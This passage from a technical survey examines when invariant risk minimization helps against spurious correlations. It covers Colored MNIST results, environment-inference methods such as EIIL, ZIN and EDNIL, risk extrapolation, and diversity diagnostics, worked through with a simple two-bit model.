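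Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turned this objection into a test in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* The test relies on a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Miller and colleagues gave it this name after finding that models' accuracy on shifted data rose almost linearly with their accuracy on familiar data, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues recount in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Many people took this as good news, since improving ordinary accuracy would be enough. Salaudeen and colleagues take it as a sign that a benchmark showing this pattern is not testing for shortcuts.

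Their reasoning is easy to follow in the two-bit model. Consider models that follow colour on a fraction $p$ of inputs and the digit on the rest. Their accuracy is

$$0.75 + 0.10\,p \;\text{ in training} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.75 + (0.25 - \beta)\,p \;\text{ in a new environment},$$

where β is the colour error rate there. If β is 0.20, relying more on colour raises both accuracies, and the models lie on a rising line. If β is 0.90, every point gained in training costs 6.5 points in the new environment. The line slopes downwards once β passes 0.25, where colour becomes a worse guide than the digit. A benchmark below that value rewards the shortcut, and a method that removes it can only lose.

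Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They then audited leading datasets, which came from DomainBed and WILDS according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Most showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were well specified for testing robustness to shortcuts. The team found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, among other datasets, and it is also the only WILDS dataset on which IRM beat ERM. This fits the criticism, though a single dataset is weak evidence.

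Accuracy on the line also depends on which models researchers compare. Suppose all of them follow colour on half of the inputs and differ only in how well they read digits, from 60% to 75% accuracy. Their overall accuracy rises from 72.5% to 80% in training, and from 35% to 42.5% when the correlation between colour and label reverses. The models lie on a rising line even though the colour shortcut does great harm. A rising line is therefore good evidence against a benchmark only if the models differ in how much they use the shortcut. Models that were all selected for accuracy on familiar data may not differ enough in this respect.

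Averaging over all test examples can also conceal the effect. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They found such groups in several benchmarks, some covering more than half of the test set. Such a search will find some examples by chance, but groups that large, whose members also share a recognisable theme, are hard to attribute to chance. This complicates the first criticism, because some benchmarks do contain harmful shortcuts that the average hides.

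Stanford HAI describes a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, where many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would score well on a test set from another hospital with the same practices, but poorly on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions of this kind, such as a pandemic, that change a shortcut without changing the task.

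### Not helping, and being unable to help

The benchmark results support the claim that IRM does not help on these datasets, with these networks and these ways of choosing λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explicitly reject the stronger reading, which some people hold, that IRM cannot help. They write that a broad negative claim is impossible to prove rigorously, and leave it to the reader to judge whether their setting is relevant. They also doubt that most of the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label cartoons.

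Ordinary training (ERM) does not always do as well as IRM. In the two-bit model, IRM provably finds a better predictor than ERM for the reversed environment. In DomainBed's reversed environment, IRM was almost 30 points more accurate than ERM when researchers chose its settings using test data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives a reason to look at the environments before the method. Adding a Colored MNIST training environment with the colour correlation reversed brought the standard methods' worst-case accuracy much closer to their median, while adding another with the usual correlation did not.

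## Does IRM help when the environments do vary the spurious feature?

A fair test of IRM has to vary how much the shortcut's reliability differs between training environments. It also has to keep the shortcut's average reliability fixed, because the ERM solution depends on that average. Results on data where the shortcut hardly changes can't show whether IRM helps when it does change.

### Varying only the gap

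Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ran such a test on Colored MNIST. They gave the two training environments colour error rates of

$$0.2 - \frac{\text{gap}}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 + \frac{\text{gap}}{2},$$

with the usual 25% label noise. Colour is then right 80% of the time on average whatever the gap, so ERM has the same reason to rely on it throughout. IRMv1 had a higher test accuracy than ERM as soon as the gap was above zero. It did better than chance from a gap of about 0.05, and as the gap widened it came close to the 70.6% of a network trained on greyscale images. Since only the gap changed, this is direct evidence that IRMv1 uses the differences between environments.

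Choe and colleagues kept λ at 10,000 for every gap. In the two-bit model with the square loss, that λ would leave a weight of only about 0.04 on colour when the gap is 0.05, so the networks needed more variation than the simplified model does. The experiment also doesn't show how a user without test data would choose a suitable λ.

Adding environments within the same range did not help. With colour error rates spread between 0.1 and 0.3, IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three and 68.4% with ten. This fits the theory, in which two environments are enough to expose a single shortcut.

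IRMv1's accuracy also depends on how much the digit's reliability varies between environments. In another experiment, the colour error rates stayed at 0.1 and 0.2 while the label noise differed between the environments, averaging 0.25. IRMv1 scored 70.4% when the two noise rates differed by 0.05. When they differed by 0.1, as much as the colour rates did, its accuracy was about 50%, and with larger differences it fell towards ERM's. IRMv1 seems to rely on whichever relation varies less. Collecting data under very different conditions may therefore reduce its accuracy if those conditions also change how well the supposedly invariant feature predicts the label.

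### The same gap, very different benefits

Choe and colleagues also changed the strength of the two features while keeping the gap at 0.1. The table shows test accuracy when the colours are mostly reversed.

| Colour error rates in training | Label noise | ERM | IRMv1 | Greyscale network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 25% | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.35 and 0.45 | 25% | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
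| 0.10 and 0.20 | None | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

IRMv1's lead over ERM falls from 48 points to 10, and then IRMv1 trails by almost two. IRM is therefore useful only when the environments are informative and ERM relies on the shortcut heavily enough to leave room for improvement.

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out when ERM follows colour. The setting is essentially the two-bit model, with a digit error rate α and a colour error rate that averages $\bar\beta$ over the training data. Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights follows colour on every input when $\bar\beta < \alpha$. If α is zero, training still gives colour some weight, but always less than the digit, so the classifier makes no mistakes in any environment.

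As shown earlier, a classifier that follows colour does worse than the digit rule only where the colour error rate exceeds α. Li gives the example of a digit rule that is right 77.5% of the time and a colour rule that is right 90% of the time in training. If colour is right 35% of the time in the new environment, the colour rule errs 65% of the time, against 22.5% for the digit rule. If colour is right 85% of the time, the colour rule errs 15% of the time and is the better choice. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut without failing outside the training distribution, and the training data can reveal only the reliance.

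For the three rows of the table, Li's model predicts ERM accuracies of 10%, 75% and 100%. The networks' results follow the same order but are less extreme. In the second and third rows, ERM scored 10.0 and 5.2 points below the greyscale network, although the model predicts no shortfall. A plausible reason is that some handwritten digits are hard to read, so the network uses colour to classify them. IRMv1 removed this shortfall in the second row but not in the third.

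Choe and colleagues suggest that in the third row the digit was such a strong clue that the differences in colour were too small by comparison for IRMv1 to exploit. The result also fits Ahuja and colleagues' argument that IRM has little advantage when the invariant features completely determine the label. Li's model does not include IRM, so it shows only when ERM needs help. In their presentation of the work, Choe and colleagues list the related limitation that ERM might work just as well if the training examples are diverse enough for IRM.

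### Linear tests without access to the test data

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, designed three small problems, each with five invariant and five spurious dimensions by default. Each problem also has a version in which a rotation mixes the features. At test time, they shuffled the spurious features across examples, so only a model that ignores them can reach the lowest error. For each method, they tried 20 random settings and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments. This rule tends to favour models that use the spurious features, so success under it is stronger evidence for a method than success with settings chosen using test data.

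The first problem is a regression whose inputs include both causes and effects of the label, with noise variance ranging from 0.1 to 2 across three environments. IRMv1 had an average squared error of 11.2, close to the 10.4 of a reference model trained with the spurious features already shuffled. ERM's error was 13.4. The mixed version gave almost the same result, so IRMv1 did not need to receive the invariant features separately.

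The second problem imitates the cows and camels example, and ERM did slightly better on it than IRMv1. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases, so the environments are quite similar. The animal features determine the label, but their scale is a hundredth of the background's, so a classifier needs very large weights to use them. IRMv1 still failed with more environments, though Aubin and colleagues drew the additional match rates from between 90% and 100%, which adds little variety. Ahuja and colleagues later solved this problem with their entropy term, which suggests that the lack of variation between environments was not the only reason IRMv1 failed.

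In the third problem, which is the most relevant to diversity, the average of the spurious features given the label points in a random direction in each environment, while the invariant features separate the classes by only a small margin. With three environments, IRMv1 had an error rate near 49%, no better than guessing. Its error approached the lowest possible at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. This is the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived, and IRMv1 achieved this low error without any help from test data.

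In *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) found that even in linear problems, IRMv1 can be unstable when the best regression coefficients change slightly, and that it can then generalise worse than ERM.

### The 2026 benchmark results

The more recent *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* measures diversity by the separation γ defined earlier. In its synthetic experiment, the rise from 20% to 100% in correctly selected invariant features, mentioned earlier, started at chance level, because the default task is to pick four invariant features out of 20. The experiment tested search and screening procedures, such as trying every subset of features, but not IRM. The result therefore shows that diversity makes the invariant features recoverable, but it does not show that IRM recovers them.

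The paper's experiments with IRM used Colored MNIST, CelebA (recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities) and Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy on the group where it was lowest, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and setting | ERM | IRM | IRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, γ = 0 | 54% | 61% | 7 points |
| Colored MNIST, γ = 0.4 (half as many images) | 69% | 76% | 7 points |
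| Colored MNIST, γ = 0.8 | 76% | 84% | 8 points |
| CelebA, strong bias | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| CelebA, weak bias | 89% | 90% | 1 point |
| Waterbirds, strong bias | 68% | 74% | 6 points |
| Waterbirds, weak bias | 84% | 86% | 2 points |

On Colored MNIST, ERM gained 22 points and IRM gained 23 from γ = 0 to γ = 0.8. This one-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that IRM benefits more from diversity than ERM does.

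IRM's lead at γ = 0 probably comes from something other than invariance. The environments there have the same distribution, so the penalty cannot distinguish the spurious feature, and the lead is too large to be chance, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The penalty may act as a general regulariser, discouraging overconfident predictions when there are only 2,000 training images, or one method may have had better settings than the other. The paper reports neither λ nor how the settings were chosen. If the same cause operates at every γ, it could also account for most of the lead in the other two Colored MNIST rows.

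Its results for different sample sizes do not settle the question. At γ = 0.4, IRM's lead in accuracy outside the training distribution fell from three points with 500 images to one point with 2,000, as one might expect if IRM reduced overfitting in general. In a separate comparison of worst-group accuracy, for which the paper does not give γ, the lead rose from two points with 1,000 images to eight with 5,000.

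The increase in γ probably also changed the average reliability of colour. The paper controls diversity through the difference in colour error rates between training environments. If γ = 0.8 is that difference and there are two environments of equal size, the lower rate is at most 0.2, so the average is between 0.4 and 0.6. Colour is then almost useless in the pooled data, and ERM would rely on it much less for that reason alone. In the design of Choe and colleagues, by contrast, the average stayed the same.

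On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means that the bias shared by the environments falls from 0.9 to 0. Weaker bias helps any method, and ERM gained 13 and 16 points while IRM's lead over it shrank. Group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the worst group's loss, beat IRM by one to five points in all four settings.

The paper's diversity diagnostic, computed on the features of an ERM network, was higher in the second setting of each of these pairs. On CelebA it rose from 0.18 to 0.38, while IRM's lead fell from six points to one. Both methods had better worst-group accuracy when the diagnostic was higher, but it was a poor predictor of whether IRM was worth using.

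The Colored MNIST task also seems to differ from the 2019 version. A model trained on greyscale images reached 93%, although 25% label noise would limit accuracy to 75%. Either the labels contained much less noise, or the researchers scored predictions against clean labels. IRM's training accuracy of 99.3% makes the first explanation more likely. The task would then resemble the noise-free one on which Choe and colleagues found ERM slightly ahead. The two studies differ in sample size and probably in tuning, so we can't tell from their disagreement which is right. But the newer study can't simply replace the older one as evidence that IRM benefits from diverse environments.

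### Invariance penalties in language models

Text experiments can build environments the way Colored MNIST does. Choe and colleagues took film-review sentences, flipped a quarter of the labels, and ended most of the positive sentences with a full stop and most of the negative ones with an exclamation mark. The punctuation was wrong 10% or 20% of the time in training and 90% of the time at test. A small network on averaged word vectors scored 30.4% with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1, compared with 61.5% when trained on the unmodified text. However, the researchers chose among 50 configurations by each one's lowest accuracy across three test sets, including the reversed one. Grunenwald and colleagues also deliberately varied the strength of the shortcut between environments. Their text experiments favoured IRM throughout, and their sensitivity analysis concerns the penalty weight λ.

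What counts as an environment is less obvious for large language models. Lopez-Paz proposes the context in which someone asks a question, such as a persona, an academic discipline or a language. He notes that nothing determines in advance which contexts are admissible, and that an answer that stays the same across them is only as good as the range of contexts the model can generate. Language models have one advantage over image classifiers, which is that their written reasoning may show that they identified a waterbird from the water behind it, provided that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

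*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) treats categories of error in wrong solutions to reasoning problems as environments. It uses IRM to explain why training on varied mistakes might help, since features that remain predictive across the categories should be more general. The paper draws an analogy with IRM's condition but does not test whether a penalty works better when the categories vary more.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) compare IRM with ERM in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. GPT-4.5 rewrote each problem in four subject areas (mathematics, medicine, law and science), keeping its logical structure, and produced the worked solutions used to train a seven-billion-parameter model. The subject areas served as environments. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

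| Method | Familiar kinds of problem | New kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.1% | 63.8% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 66.7% |
| Invariant gradient alignment | 81.0% | 77.0% |

Invariant gradient alignment, the paper's own method, weakens parameter updates that are inconsistent across subject areas. IRM scored three points higher than ERM, but it is hard to attribute this gain to removing shortcuts, because IRM also did better on familiar problems, where giving up a useful shortcut should lower accuracy.

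There is also reason to doubt the ERM baseline. When Cheng and colleagues removed the weakening step from their method and simply averaged the updates from all four subjects, accuracy on new problems was about nine points higher than ERM's on the three benchmarks they compared, even though this version and ERM appear to use the same data and objective. The unexplained difference is three times as large as IRM's lead over ERM.

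They also varied the number of subject areas. Their method lost 2.6 points when they used two areas instead of four, and 12.6 when they used one. This supports training on varied material, but the number of areas does not measure how much any shortcut differs between them. They also did not repeat the test with IRM.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, apply an IRM-like penalty when they correct individual facts in models that handle images and text. They train on the edited prompt, a rephrased version and unrelated prompts. The correction should also apply to the rephrased prompt but should not change the model's answers to the unrelated ones. In their tests, a penalty weight of 0.0001 was too weak and 0.01 was too strong.

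The closest test of diversity used several rephrasings of each prompt instead of one. Success on rephrased prompts fell slightly, from 64.4% to 63.6%. Su and colleagues suspect that the extra versions introduced noise. However, the experiment changed a part of the method that matches the features of original and rephrased prompts, not the invariance penalty. None of these ablations on large language models holds a shortcut's average strength fixed while varying how much that strength differs between environments.

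### An experiment that would settle the question

Choe and colleagues varied the gap at a fixed average but did not choose λ by a rule that a user could follow. Aubin and colleagues used such a rule but varied the number of environments, not the size of the differences between them. A decisive experiment would vary the gap at a fixed average and choose λ by such a rule. It would also tune ERM and IRM with equal effort and test both in a reversed environment that played no part in choosing the settings.

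The two-bit model shows that this is feasible. Suppose the digit gives the wrong label 25% of the time, and colour gives the wrong label 5%, 20% and 35% of the time in three equally large training environments. Leave-one-domain-out validation then gives the following accuracies.

| Colour error rate in the environment left out | ERM | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 75% |
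| 0.35 | 65% | 75% |
| Average | 73.3% | 75% |

The invariant predictor scores slightly higher on average and clearly higher in the worst case, so validation would select it. IRM would still be needed, because colour mispredicts the label only 20% of the time in the full training set. ERM trained on all three environments would therefore rely on colour, and its accuracy would be 10% if colour's error rate rose to 90%.

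With rates of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the average is the same, but validation on left-out environments fails. ERM scores 85%, 80% and 75% on those environments, so validation would select it even if IRM had found the invariant predictor. The experiment should therefore cover a range of gaps between the rates and report separately whether IRM found a good model and whether validation selected it.

It should also include a control with randomly shuffled environment labels. Shuffling keeps the images and the average bias the same but removes the differences between environments. Any lead that IRM keeps over ERM in this control comes from something other than invariance, as do the unexplained seven points at γ = 0. If IRM's lead is close to zero with shuffled labels and grows with the gap when the labels are correct, the variation between environments helps IRM.

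## Can missing variation be supplied?

IRM needs environments that differ in how reliable the shortcut is, and many datasets don't provide them. In some, conditions varied, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from. In others, the shortcut was equally reliable everywhere. Missing environment labels might be recoverable from the data, but variation that never occurred has to come from another source.

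### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL that needs no environment labels. It has three steps:

1. Train a *reference model* on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Hold this model fixed and split the examples into two groups so that it violates the invariance condition as badly as possible.
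3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM or a similar method, using the two groups as environments.

Step 2 turns the IRMv1 penalty around, maximising it over the split instead of minimising it over the model. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to the multiplier in the penalty, and let $q_i(e)$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $e$. EIIL chooses these probabilities to maximise

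$$\sum_e \Big|\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,g_i \,\Big|.$$

The best split puts examples with positive derivatives in one group and those with negative derivatives in the other. The table shows the derivatives for the ERM predictor in the two-bit model, with error rates of 25% for the digit and 15% for colour.

| Digit | Colour | Share of the data | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% | −0.10 |
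| Wrong | Right | 21.25% | −0.21 |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% | +0.40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% | +1.68 |

The ERM prediction always has the same sign as the colour bit, so EIIL splits the data by whether colour matches the label, which is the ideal split described earlier.

On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. The inferred groups can work better than the original environments because colour's reliability differs much more between the inferred groups. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports that inferred groups make invariant learning possible even when all the training images come from one environment.

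Some of this gain may come from rebalancing the data. Each environment's loss is an average over its own examples, so both groups count equally in IRM's objective, even though one group has 85% of the data in the two-bit model. With equal weights, colour matches the label half the time, and minimising the loss would give the invariant predictor even at λ = 0. On census data, however, Creager and colleagues found that EIIL needed all its components for the best result.

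Their larger experiments used Group DRO in step 3, so they test the inferred groups but not IRM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when Group DRO had the true group labels. On CivilComments, it rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true labels.

### The reference model has to rely on the shortcut

If the digit predicts the label better than colour does, the ERM prediction has the same sign as the digit bit. EIIL then splits the data by whether the digit matches the label. As shown earlier, this split leads IRM to keep colour.

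Creager and colleagues observed this on Colored MNIST by varying the label noise while colour mispredicted the label 15% of the time on average. With label noise above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, where ERM works well, EIIL failed. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked at every noise level, which confirms that the original reference model caused the failure.

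It is hard to select a reference model that relies mainly on the shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues got better results from partly trained reference models, perhaps because networks learn easy features such as background colour first. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, found that ordinary validation can lead to the wrong stopping point. EIIL scored 95.8% in validation with a reference model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100, but its test results were much worse with the 500-step model. In their main comparison, EIIL classified 68.6% of water birds on land correctly, compared with 72.8% for ERM.

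### The same data with the roles exchanged

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can avoid this problem using only inputs and labels. Their result concerns data in which the shortcut varies but the environment labels are missing, whereas the earlier argument about identical environments concerned data in which the shortcut does not vary.

Their example has two environments of equal size and two possible processes behind the data.

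| Process | Digit right in the two environments | Colour right in the two environments |
|---|---|---|
| Digit invariant | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Colour invariant | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

In both processes, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time on average and colour 85%, and their errors are independent given the label. Pooling the environments therefore produces the shares in the previous table for both processes. A method given only the pooled data must return the same model for both, although the right model uses the digit in one process and colour in the other. With environment labels, IRM can identify the right feature in each case.

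The general theorem covers any distribution whose spurious features carry information about the label. In the simplest case, the proof reverses the order in which the data are generated. It draws the spurious feature first, then the label given that feature, and finally the original invariant feature given both. This reproduces the data distribution exactly, but the formerly spurious feature now causes the label.

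Lin and colleagues built an image dataset for each process and reversed the spurious feature at test.

| Method | Test accuracy, digit invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL's success on the original Colored MNIST therefore depends on the assumption that ERM relies mainly on the spurious feature, and the data cannot confirm this.

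### What an auxiliary variable must satisfy

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses an extra variable $Z$ that comes with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ assigns examples to $K$ environments using $Z$ alone. For a shared classifier $w$ and representation Φ, the method searches for the assignment that maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho,k}(w\circ\Phi)-\min_{w_k}R_{\rho,k}(w_k\circ\Phi)\Big],$$

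where $R_{\rho,k}$ is the loss on the examples in environment $k$. Each term measures how much that environment would gain from its own classifier. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus this penalty.

Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the conditional entropy of the label given $X$, which is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier using $X$ can reach. ZIN recovers the invariant features $X_v$ under two conditions:

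- For every assignment ρ, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Knowing the environment adds nothing once the invariant features are known.
- For every spurious feature $X_s$, some assignment makes $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z))$ at least a positive constant. Some split by $Z$ therefore exposes each shortcut.

These conditions are sufficient for selecting features with flexible classifiers, if every feature adds some information about the label and combining a spurious feature with others does not hide its instability. They are also necessary, although the proof for the second condition needs one more assumption. ZIN loses an invariant feature if the first condition fails, and keeps a spurious one if the second fails.

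In the two-bit model, let $Z$ record which of two countries an image comes from, with colour error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Knowing the country does not help a model that uses the digit, but it lowers the entropy of the label given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. Both conditions hold, the second only narrowly.

The first condition also explains why the split must not depend freely on the label or on individual examples. If it could, there would always be a split that makes the invariant feature look unstable, such as separating images by whether the digit correctly predicts the label. EIIL has this freedom because it chooses a group for each example separately. $Z$ should therefore be neither a cause nor an effect of the label, and judging this takes some causal knowledge.

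In a simulation where the shortcut was right 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, ZIN received only the time of each example. Its worst test accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM given the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. When trained on older houses to predict the prices of newer ones, with the year of construction as $Z$, ZIN had an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with ten-year environments.

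The results on photographs are encouraging but match the theory less closely. The task was to recognise smiling, with gender as a shortcut, and $Z$ consisted of other annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, against 47.6% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which probably violates the first condition because smiling raises the cheeks. On satellite data, location worked better as $Z$ than climate did (66.1% against 62.5% in a new region). Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that climate is informative about land cover.

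### Several heads instead of a reference model

Huang and colleagues try to infer environments without a carefully chosen reference model or an auxiliary variable. Their method, EDNIL, uses a network with a shared body and several output heads, one for each inferred environment. An example's probability of belonging to environment $e$ is proportional to $\exp(-\text{loss}_e/\tau)$, where $\text{loss}_e$ is the loss of head $e$ on that example and $\tau$ is a constant. Each example therefore tends to be assigned to the environment whose head best predicts its label.

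Training makes these assignments more distinct, subject to two penalties. One keeps the assignments independent of the label, because the heads could otherwise sort the examples by label. On the census data, removing this penalty cut accuracy under reversed correlations from 77.5% to 41.3%. The other penalty keeps the current IRM model's loss similar across the inferred environments, which discourages a split along features that IRM already treats as invariant. Training alternates between the two models.

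On a version of Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, EDNIL scored 75.2% when the colours reversed, the same as IRM with the ideal split and 12 points higher than EIIL. For water birds on land, it scored 78.6%, compared with 72.8% for ERM and 83.2% for IRM with the ideal split. Huang and colleagues tuned the settings on data resembling the training set, which makes these results more credible than results from settings tuned on test data.

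EDNIL assumes that the environment is independent of the label and affects only the spurious features and their relation to the label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow this pattern. Even when the data do, Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies. On the two-bit data, the heads can split examples by whether colour is right, with IRM learning the digit, or by whether the digit is right, with IRM learning colour. Both outcomes are stable because both penalties are zero in each case. The initial ERM training and the relative difficulty of the two features probably decide which outcome occurs.

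Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, classify graphs such as molecules without inferring environments. They assume that the part of a graph that determines its label varies less in distribution across environments than the rest does. This assumption is plausible for molecules whose properties depend on a few functional groups. It would not help in the two-bit model, where each bit is +1 half the time in every environment and only the relation between colour and label changes.

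### Extrapolating the losses

If the environments are known but too similar, one can try to exaggerate their differences. V-REx is a simpler version of a method called MM-REx, which Krueger and colleagues also introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. MM-REx minimises the largest weighted sum of the environment losses, where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. With $m$ environments and a lower limit $a_{\min}$ on each weight, this is

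$$\max_{\sum_e a_e = 1,\; a_e \ge a_{\min}} \sum_e a_e R^e(f) \;=\; (1 - m\,a_{\min})\max_e R^e(f) + a_{\min}\sum_e R^e(f).$$

The method works because expected loss is linear in the data distribution. In the two-bit model with colour error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, weights of −3 and 4 give an error rate of −3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The weighted loss equals the loss in an environment where colour is useless, although the data contain no such environment. When $a_{\min}$ is −3 or lower, MM-REx selects the invariant predictor, because that predictor has a loss of 0.375 at every colour error rate and every other predictor has a higher loss when the rate is 0.5. Group DRO uses non-negative weights, so it can only reach error rates between 0.1 and 0.2.

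| Colour error rates in training | Weights that reach 0.5 | Growth in sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | −3 and 4 | 5 times |
| 0.14 and 0.16 | −17 and 18 | 25 times |
| 0.149 and 0.151 | −174.5 and 175.5 | 247 times |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | None | – |

In the last row, the two losses are equal for every predictor. Since the weights sum to 1, any weighted sum of the two equals that same loss, so reweighting adds no information.

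In the other rows, reweighting magnifies any difference between the environments, including accidental ones. Suppose that in the third row the measured digit error rates are 0.2495 and 0.2505 instead of exactly 0.25, which are typical deviations for samples of 750,000 images. The weights that bring colour's error rate to 0.5 also bring the digit's to 0.425, so the digit looks almost useless too. The last column assumes equally precise loss estimates in both environments.

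Krueger and colleagues base the method on the assumption that future differences resemble those between training environments but may be larger. They also note that negative weights can produce negative probabilities. For example, weights of 4 and −3 in the first row give a colour error rate of −0.2. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy was 66.1% for MM-REx and 68.7% for V-REx, which they found simpler and more stable.

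### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

The same idea does not carry over directly to IRMv1, whose penalty squares an average and is therefore not linear in the data distribution. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's derivative before averaging:

$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\text{loss}(w\cdot\Phi(x),\,y)\big|^2\Big].$$

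They then replace the IRMv1 penalty with one of two others:

$$C_{\text{mm}} = (1 - m\,\alpha_{\min})\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e, \qquad C_{\text{v}} = \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\{J_e\}) + \sum_e J_e.$$

Here $\alpha_{\min}$ may be negative, as in MM-REx, and γ is the weight on the variance, unrelated to the earlier separation measure.

$J_e$ is never smaller than the original penalty, and it isn't zero for an invariant predictor. In the two-bit model, $J_e$ is 0.188 in every environment for the invariant predictor, but 0.099 and 0.180 for the ERM predictor at colour error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Without extrapolation, both new penalties are therefore lower for the ERM predictor. At these error rates, $C_{\text{mm}}$ is lower for the invariant predictor only when $\alpha_{\min}$ is below about −0.09. If the rates are 0.14 and 0.16, $\alpha_{\min}$ has to be below about −2.5. If both rates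 are 0.15, $C_{\text{mm}}$ is lower for the ERM predictor whatever $\alpha_{\min}$ is.

This analysis fits the regression experiments by Yoshida and Slavakis, in which the scale of one environment moved towards that of the other. The table gives the mean squared weight on the spurious inputs.

| Scales of the two environments | IRMv1 | With $C_{\text{mm}}$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.205 | 0.131 | 36% |
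| 0.2 and 1 | 0.464 | 0.206 | 56% |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.686 | 0.564 | 18% |

The error in the weights on the causal inputs fell by up to 72%, again in the middle row. Extrapolation helped least where the environments were most alike, although the results in the first row varied so much between runs that they are uncertain.

The gains were smaller on images. With $C_{\text{v}}$, IRMv1's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.1% on Colored MNIST but by at most half a percentage point on each of the other three datasets. With $C_{\text{mm}}$, average accuracy over the four datasets fell from 68.2% to 68.0%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to the maximum in the formula, which can switch abruptly from one environment to another during training. Both penalties made the predicted probabilities somewhat better calibrated.

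### Checking whether variation is missing

Before trying to add variation, one can estimate how much there already is. The diagnostic from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, described earlier, is the median over features of

$$v_j = \max_e \hat\rho_j^{(e)} - \min_e \hat\rho_j^{(e)},$$

where $\hat\rho_j^{(e)}$ is the correlation of feature $j$ with the label in environment $e$. If the median is small, the paper advises collecting more diverse environments before collecting more examples from similar ones.

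In the two-bit model, colour's correlation with the label is 1 − 2β. If colour's error rates in the two environments are 0.1 and 0.2, its correlation has a range of 0.2, while the digit's has a range of zero. But if colour is wrong 15% of the time in both environments, its range is also zero, so it looks as stable as the digit and more useful, with a correlation of 0.7 against 0.5. Although a wide range is evidence that a feature is unstable, a narrow one may only mean that nobody sampled the conditions under which the feature changes.

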